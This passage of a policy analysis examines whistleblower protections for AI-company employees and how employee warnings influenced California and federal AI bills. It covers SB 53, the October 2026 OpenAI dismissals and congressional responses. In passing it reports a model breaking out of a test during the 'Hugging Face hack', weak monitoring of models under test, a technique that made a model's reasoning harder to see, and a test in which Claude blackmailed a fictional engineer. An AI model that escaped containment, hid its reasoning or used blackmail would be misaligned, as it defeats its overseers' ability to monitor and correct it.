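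Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the need for it with the Hugging Face hack. They write that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned a government body beforehand that the model might break out of its test, because federal law for private companies mostly covers specific kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of violations. New York is an exception.

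They also argue that the "substantial and specific" standard has applied to federal employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. That is true, but the courts do not accept every sincere fear. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), which concerned a park police chief who had warned about understaffing, a federal appeals court considered how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm was. An engineer who reported that a model on sale was giving good instructions for making a pathogen would probably meet that standard. One who warned that the company's models would escape human control in three years might not, although many AI safety researchers would consider that the more important warning.

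Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. The amendment also covers contractors. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act has a whistleblower section as well.

None of these had become law by August, when Sayidali and colleagues called the defence bill the proposal's best chance of a vote. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) expected none of the main bills regulating AI to pass in 2026, though they were discussing broader proposals. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

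### One researcher, four acts

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco tests models for dangerous capabilities at a large frontier developer and supervises nobody. She supports a new state safety bill that her company is lobbying against.

| What she does | Sections 1101 and 1102 (politics) | Section 7 (acting together) | Section 1102.5 (violations) | SB 53 (catastrophic risks) | Proposed federal act |
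|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Signs a public letter for the bill | Probably protect her | Uncertain | No | No | No |
| (b) Cites an internal test result in the letter | Protect the opinion, not the disclosure | Probably not | Not for telling the public | Not for telling the public | Not for telling the public |
| (c) Discusses the bill privately with an advocacy group | Probably protect her | Only if she acts with or for colleagues | No | No | No |
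| (d) Reports a danger to California's attorney general | Probably not | Probably not | Only if she reasonably suspects a violation | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic or the company has broken SB 53 | Would cover smaller dangers reported to federal authorities |

(a) Her signature alone is political activity, so sections 1101 and 1102 are her best defence. Section 7 might also help because she signed with colleagues, but that depends on what they asked for. If the letter supports the bill because the bill would protect employees from retaliation, the link to their working conditions is clear. If it covers only biological weapons and cyberattacks, as the quoted parts of the September 2024 statement did, the company can argue that the signatories were acting as citizens. The whistleblower laws don't protect her, since she has not reported anything.

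A signatory who also discloses a confidential test result gives the company a lawful reason to dismiss her. It can say that it is punishing the breach of confidentiality and has no objection to her opinion of the bill. She would have to persuade a court that this was a pretext, perhaps by showing that colleagues who shared similar results without criticising the company kept their jobs.

The company might also sue her. Federal trade secret law gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret to an official or a lawyer, but only in confidence and only to report a suspected violation of law. A letter on a public website wouldn't qualify because it isn't confidential. She could reduce the risk by citing a result the company has already published, though a governor is less likely to learn anything new from it.

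(c) A private conversation with the advocacy group about the bill has nearly the same protection as the letter, because California counts associating with others for a cause as political activity. If she meets the group alone and on her own behalf, section 7 does not apply. The group is not a government agency, so the whistleblower laws do not cover what she tells it about the company, even if the group works closely with the bill's sponsor.

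She may also find it hard to show what the conversation was about. Anyone can read a public letter, but if her company learned that she had been messaging the group, it could suspect her of leaking. OpenAI's subpoena to Encode showed that a company may also ask the group for the messages.

(d) Her report to the attorney general is the only act that the whistleblower laws were written for. Section 1102.5 protects her if she reasonably believes the company is breaking the law, which since January 2026 could include violating the safety framework it published under SB 53. If the danger breaks no law, SB 53 still protects her, but only if the danger is catastrophic, because her job is to test for such dangers.

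The signatories of 2024 had less protection than a signatory would have today. SB 53 did not exist, so a signatory who told the attorney general about a danger that broke no law would have had to rely on section 1102.5, which is narrower.

The company may punish a signatory for one act and say it was for another. If she does several such things in the same month, a court will have to work out which one she was fired for, and the company holds most of the evidence.

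### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety. The dispute concerned their contacts with outside safety researchers and their handling of company information, not support for a bill.

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. The company had let the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the hack, and Korbak was their technical contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that, according to the three, she coined "pacing" as a word for slowing AI down. OpenAI had endorsed the July staff letter that used the word, so it is unlikely to have dismissed her for supporting the idea.

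The trouble seems to have begun on 1 September, when The Information described a technique that improved the performance of OpenAI's unreleased Astra model but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

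The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that the company found they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him. That could be a sign of concealment, but many people in security-conscious fields use the setting by habit. The setting also meant that neither side could produce the full conversations to settle the matter.

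OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an internal memo, a research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss employees for raising concerns.

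OpenAI had reason to be nervous. Weeks earlier, authorities had arrested a man accused of bugging one of its meeting rooms. Competitors would also want details of an unreleased model's design, and a company that cannot trust its staff with those details may have to keep them from its safety researchers.

The three denied sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and denied being The Information's source. In a letter published on 8 October, they wrote that the abrupt dismissals were frightening their former colleagues into silence. They also feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR or give outside auditors less access. OpenAI replied that it was still committed to outside evaluation.

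Each said the company gave a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak said it told him orally, without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting work and that the IT department had not removed it when she asked.

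The three explanations do not by themselves show a pretext, because each person could have broken a different rule. Wang's reply explains why she still had access to the mailbox, but not whether she used it after she stopped needing it. OpenAI's public explanation is vaguer, since "mishandling sensitive information" could mean anything from giving away a model's design to opening the wrong inbox. The company may have withheld the details to protect its secrets or the privacy of the three people. Until it releases them, nobody outside the company can check whether it treated the three fairly. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for the details at the end of October.

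The letter says that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before he shared them, so he and OpenAI may disagree over whether what was left was confidential. Similarly, Aschenbrenner said he had shown three outside researchers a harmless brainstorming document, and OpenAI called it a leak. A researcher may be better placed than a security officer to judge which details are technically important, but the company sets the policy and decides whether someone has broken it.

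None of the laws in the worked example clearly protects the three for talking to METR or Redwood, which are neither government agencies nor part of OpenAI's management. They would have a better claim if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them for warnings they gave inside the company. According to the Wall Street Journal's account in Free Press Journal, the three had campaigned inside OpenAI for AI systems that people can see into and outsiders can check. To use SB 53, they would have to connect that campaign to a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and show that the campaign contributed to their dismissals.

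Using a personal phone gave employees little protection. California's Labor Code generally forbids employers from asking for employees' private messages, but it makes an exception for messages the employer reasonably believes are relevant to a misconduct investigation, and an investigation of a suspected leak easily qualifies.

Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the dismissals show AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly less true under SB 53, which requires developers to report some incidents to the state. But METR and Redwood could examine the Hugging Face records only because OpenAI let them. The employee who dealt with METR for OpenAI then lost his job, and he says it was because of how he handled those dealings.

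For staff who want to help an advocacy group with a bill, the case makes act (c) look riskier than the law alone suggests. They can safely say they support the bill. But a group drafting a rule on safety tests also wants to know which tests companies run, how long they take and where they fail, and much of that is confidential. An employee might believe a general answer reveals nothing confidential and later learn that the company disagrees. Deleting the messages would make it harder to prove the conversation was harmless, but keeping them would leave a record the company could ask to see.

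## How much weight lawmakers gave insiders

Lawmakers have often quoted AI company employees, and California's whistleblower protections resemble what some of those employees asked for. But no lawmaker is known to have said that an employee letter changed a vote or a decision. Quotation is weak evidence of influence, because politicians quote people who support what they already plan to do. A bill whose wording changes to match what employees requested is better evidence, though other people may have requested the same thing.

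### Quotations in Sacramento

"A Right to Warn" was used most prominently two weeks after publication, in the staff analysis for SB 1047's hearing on 18 June 2024. That analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), opens with three paragraphs of the letter. Staff then cited the signatories' complaint that companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know, and wrote that the bill would strengthen those obligations. They quoted the letter's warning about human extinction again when they summed up the bill's merits.

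Lawmakers carelessly credited the letter only to OpenAI employees, although Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) had made clear that two of the 13 signatories came from Google DeepMind.

Opponents of the bill had more effect on its details than the employees did. Committee staff used the employees' letter to explain why California needed a bill, but they quoted the California Chamber of Commerce's objections before rewriting two of the bill's main rules. The employees had addressed their requests to companies, so they had given the committee no clauses to adopt.

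Staff also cited a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and listed Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis among its signatories. A legislator who doubted a group of mostly former employees might have found these chief executives harder to dismiss.

A year later, staff relied more on the companies' own publications. In the committee's July 2025 analysis of SB 53, they quoted Google's report that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. They also quoted OpenAI's statement that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and described an Anthropic test in which Claude blackmailed a fictional engineer. Daniel Kokotajlo appears only in a footnote, as the lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*.

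Once companies published such results themselves, legislators had less need for employees to tell them that the models might be dangerous. They still needed employees to tell them about things a company would rather not publish, such as a breach of its own safety procedures.

### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress wrote to OpenAI at least three times in the summer of 2024. In July, a group of senators asked about "recent reports" on the company's safety and employment practices, in a letter that Senator Schatz's office published. On 1 August, Senator Grassley wrote about its non-disclosure agreements, citing a letter that OpenAI whistleblowers had sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission a month earlier. A week later, Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan asked about whistleblower protections "in order to understand whether federal intervention may be necessary", according to The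 Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024).

All three letters followed disclosures about what OpenAI had done. Unlike an employee's opinion of a bill, an allegation about a contract or a safety test gives lawmakers something to ask the company about.

Grassley's letter is also part of the clearest link between insiders and a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which he introduced nine months later. But he had been campaigning for whistleblower protections for years, and in the letter he cited his own 2014 complaint that federal agencies were ignoring a rule against gagging whistleblowers. The OpenAI disclosures seem to have directed his existing support for whistleblowers to a new industry.

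### The Senate hearing of September 2024

On 17 September 2024 four former insiders testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. They were William Saunders; Helen Toner, who had sat on the OpenAI board that briefly removed Altman in 2023; Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her; and David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta.

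Saunders made the most specific allegation, saying that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also thought artificial general intelligence could arrive in as little as three years.

Toner told the senators that the public underestimated how seriously the companies took that goal, and that many people working towards it thought it could lead to human extinction. She recommended transparency rules, outside audits and better whistleblower protection. Harris called voluntary self-regulation a myth. Mitchell focused on everyday development, arguing that companies did too little before releasing a system to foresee how people would use and misuse it.

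The senators asked about secrecy inside the companies, protection for employees who speak up and whether anyone could rely on voluntary promises. Blumenthal and Hawley already favoured regulation. A year earlier they had published a framework that would have required developers of the most advanced models to obtain a licence. In September 2025 they introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. Congress has not passed it. Hawley also co-sponsored Grassley's whistleblower bill.

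Both senators wanted strict rules before any of the four testified, so the hearing can't be why they wanted them. It may have given them more evidence and made them more determined.

### Twenty House Democrats write to OpenAI

Lawmakers responded more quickly when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about "apparent whistleblowers", as Constantin reports. They asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

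The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face hack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

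Earlier that month, OpenAI had attributed the dismissals to the mishandling of sensitive information and alleged a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*. The lawmakers took the researchers' side by calling them "apparent whistleblowers", though nobody outside the company could settle the dispute.

At about the same time, OpenAI announced that it had replayed the Hugging Face hack with new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The result is encouraging, but it also suggests that the two employees had been right about the old monitors.

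Casar had been pressing OpenAI since before the dismissals. On 10 August he led dozens of members in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic about security lapses, and on 2 September he called OpenAI's response insufficient because it had not released its logs, according to Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026). More members signed the August letter about the hack than the October letter about the researchers, though the October letter came in the last week of an election campaign, when members had other demands on their time.

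The twenty belonged to the minority party, so they could not compel OpenAI to answer. Democrats won both houses in November, and their committees will be able to issue subpoenas when the party takes control in January 2027.

### From the 2024 letter to SB 53

"A Right to Warn" criticized whistleblower laws for covering only illegal acts. SB 1047's whistleblower clause had the same gap at the time. The June 2024 staff analysis recorded Scott Wiener's promise to work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to expand the protections. The version that reached Governor Newsom in September covered dangers that broke no law.

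This is the best evidence that employees influenced the wording of a bill. The committee's staff opened with the letter, Wiener agreed to the expansion two weeks after the letter appeared, and the new wording closed the gap that the signatories had described. The evidence is still circumstantial, because staff did not say why Wiener agreed and an employment lawyer could have spotted the same problem.

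Newsom vetoed that bill, but Wiener put similar protections into SB 53. Senate Judiciary Committee staff argued in their April 2025 analysis that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate AI models without inside information, and that whistleblowers are often "the last line of defense". The signatories of the 2024 letter had made much the same argument, but staff did not cite them.

The bill's sponsors, Encode and two other organisations, wrote that researchers and engineers would probably be the first to know about a danger, but that their contracts could stop them from telling even the government. They also wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes for raising concerns. If so, requiring such a process would have placed little extra burden on those companies.

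Encode's general counsel had exchanged messages with former OpenAI employees, so insiders may have contributed to arguments the committee received under Encode's name, though the public record would not show it.

Newsom's working group published its report in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. They wrote that a company could do something risky that broke its own safety policy but no law, such as releasing a model without following its protocol. They suggested that legislators consider protecting a broader range of good-faith reports.

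Their example closely resembles Kokotajlo's account of the unapproved test in India. But in the passage that legislative staff quoted, they based the point on a survey of whistleblower laws in several jurisdictions and did not mention him or any other employee.

The group did not think insiders were enough, either. It compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about cancer, and recommended that developers disclose their risk assessments. It also argued that developers are "simply inadequate" to understand the technology fully on their own, so outsiders should test the models too. On that view, even an employee who could speak freely might not know how dangerous a model was.

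In March 2025, three months before the group's final report, SB 53 already protected reports of dangers that broke no law. Staff still wrote in July that the bill took the group's whistleblower recommendations into account, and the committee's September analysis again traces the bill to the group. On whistleblowers, the group mostly gave Newsom an independent reason to accept what Wiener had already drafted.

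The table compares the main requests in the 2024 letter with the bills.

| What the signatories wanted | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for reporting dangers that break no law | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees, and outside firms that work on catastrophic risk | Only employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |
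| An anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company | Yes | Yes | Yes, at large developers |
| No agreements against criticising the company | Only if they block a protected report | Only if they block a protected report | Only if they block a protected report |
| Freedom to go public when other routes fail | No | No | No |

Employees therefore got much of what they wanted on reporting to the authorities but nothing on warning the public. Wiener's office also narrowed SB 53's protections shortly before the bill passed, which left the law closer to the companies' position than to the signatories'.

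### What Anthropic obtained as a company

Anthropic's influence on these bills is much easier to trace than that of employees. Within about a month of the company's July 2024 letter on SB 1047, the appropriations committee had made many of the changes Anthropic wanted. Wiener said at the time that he had accepted a number of the company's proposals and believed he had addressed its core concerns. He has not said anything comparable about an employee letter.

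SB 53 later met several requests that Anthropic had made without success in 2024, on the reporting deadline, contractors, and customer checks for cloud providers.

Anthropic also seems to have influenced SB 53 while the bill was pending. On 7 July 2025 the company published its own proposal for transparency rules. By the hearing on 16 July, Wiener had agreed to exempt companies with annual revenue of $100 million or less, and staff noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned that threshold. The final law raised the figure to $500 million.

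Unlike its employees, the company could offer an endorsement in return for changes, and it wrote while the committee could still make them. Most of the employees who backed SB 1047 signed a statement in September, after the legislature had finished with the text. They had also kept the statement general enough for more than 100 people to sign, so it contained little that anyone could turn into an amendment.

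Anthropic's employees may have influenced the company's letters from inside, so they may deserve some credit for its success. Companies didn't always get their way either. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though Amodei had told him that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

### Votes and decisions in the states

The votes on SB 1047 give little sign that insiders persuaded anyone. The California Senate had already passed the bill almost unanimously two weeks before "A Right to Warn" was published. When the bill came back, the Senate approved it by a smaller margin. That vote came a week after Saunders and Kokotajlo had written to legislative leaders. Employees may have kept the bill from losing more votes while companies were lobbying against it, but nobody can measure that.

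SB 53 became law the following year without any known staff letter, so a safety law could pass without employees campaigning publicly for it. Comparing the two bills is a little unfair to the employees, though, because SB 53 was much weaker and followed the advice of Newsom's own experts.

SB 53's narrower scope, the working group's backing and the companies' milder opposition explain better than public opinion does why Newsom signed it after vetoing SB 1047. He vetoed SB 1047 even though a clear majority of Californians favoured it in the poll that people on both sides had helped to word.

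Neither Gavin Newsom, Senator Scott Wiener nor Alex Bores is known to have credited an employee letter with changing a vote, an amendment or a decision to sign a bill. When Wiener's office published endorsements of SB 53, it credited the working group and did not identify anyone it quoted as an employee of a frontier developer.

In 2026 Senator Scott Wiener, Bores and the Illinois legislator Daniel Didech called on AI companies to slow down together under an independently verified agreement. In the announcement from Wiener's office, they described the Hugging Face hack as "a warning shot" and did not cite any warnings from staff. But they named their proposal the Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, and more than 1,100 employees had used the word "pacing" in July. The lawmakers may have got the idea from the employees and seen it as urgent because of the hack.

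### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The largest reaction to an insider came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and gave up his equity. He wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

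A Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026), described the response to the warning as broader than the response to earlier staff warnings, and as including lawmakers who rarely argue about AI. This is evidence that lawmakers paid attention, but it doesn't show whether the warning changed anyone's plans.

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one bill, but the timing contradicts this. Ted Cruz said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. In late July, more than a month before Coxon spoke, Thune had already told Reuters that the bill had occupied him "for quite a while".

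Coxon's post may have led senators to move faster in September. Two days after it, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. But senators also had other reasons to hurry, since several AI models had broken into outside systems that summer and OpenAI itself announced the same week that it wanted mandatory national safety requirements.

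Other members mostly used the moment to promote policies they already wanted. Ted Lieu had a bipartisan bill that would require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Bernie Sanders said he and Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and they did that month. Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI, which Lieu had also suggested privately to Democratic leaders.

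The election also affected what members said and did. Democrats made most of the calls for action, and many promised to act in 2027 if they won a majority. They risked little by demanding a law from a House that Republicans controlled and that had four working days left before the election. Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency, and the Speaker instead scheduled a vote on a narrow bill about data centres.

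Some members found Coxon unconvincing. The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee, partly to save staff from learning about AI.

That reaction points to a weakness in using insiders as forecasters. A member of Congress can reject a prediction about the end of the decade without checking anything. It is harder to dismiss a claim that OpenAI's executives ignored two employees who complained about monitoring, because a committee could ask for the emails.

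Julie Menin, the Speaker of the New York City Council, asked Coxon to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of large AI companies, as the council considered a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Menin had urged AI whistleblowers in general to come forward. The council's package was then open to public testimony, unlike the Senate's bill, so Coxon had a better chance to influence its details.

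### Insiders and the federal bills of 2026

Insiders influenced Grassley's bill more than any other federal proposal. Sayidali and colleagues begin their case for stronger federal whistleblower protection with Kokotajlo's choice and the 2024 letter, although they write as advocates, not legislators.

The broader safety bills have weaker connections to insiders. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would require frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) does not list whistleblower protection among the main provisions, and neither sponsor mentions employees in the statements it quotes.

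Obernolte may have seen no need to include it because he was already sponsoring the House version of Grassley's bill. Trahan, an original co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, had questioned Altman about whistleblowers in 2024. She therefore knew about the insiders' complaints, and they may have contributed to her interest in the bill, but she has not said so.

The FRONTIER Act would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. If those standards replaced SB 53, employees in California could lose that law's protection for reporting catastrophic dangers unless Congress also passed Grassley's bill or a similar one.

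The Senate negotiators' draft would create the same problem. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. That blocking power is much closer to what Saunders and Kokotajlo supported in 2024 than anything in SB 53. But Kokotajlo had signed the December 2025 letter against preemption, whose signatories refused to give up state laws even in exchange for the whistleblower bill they wanted.

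No staff letter is known to have endorsed either proposal by name. A senator could quote "Pacing the Frontier" to argue for the draft without knowing whether most of the employees who signed it would support the draft.
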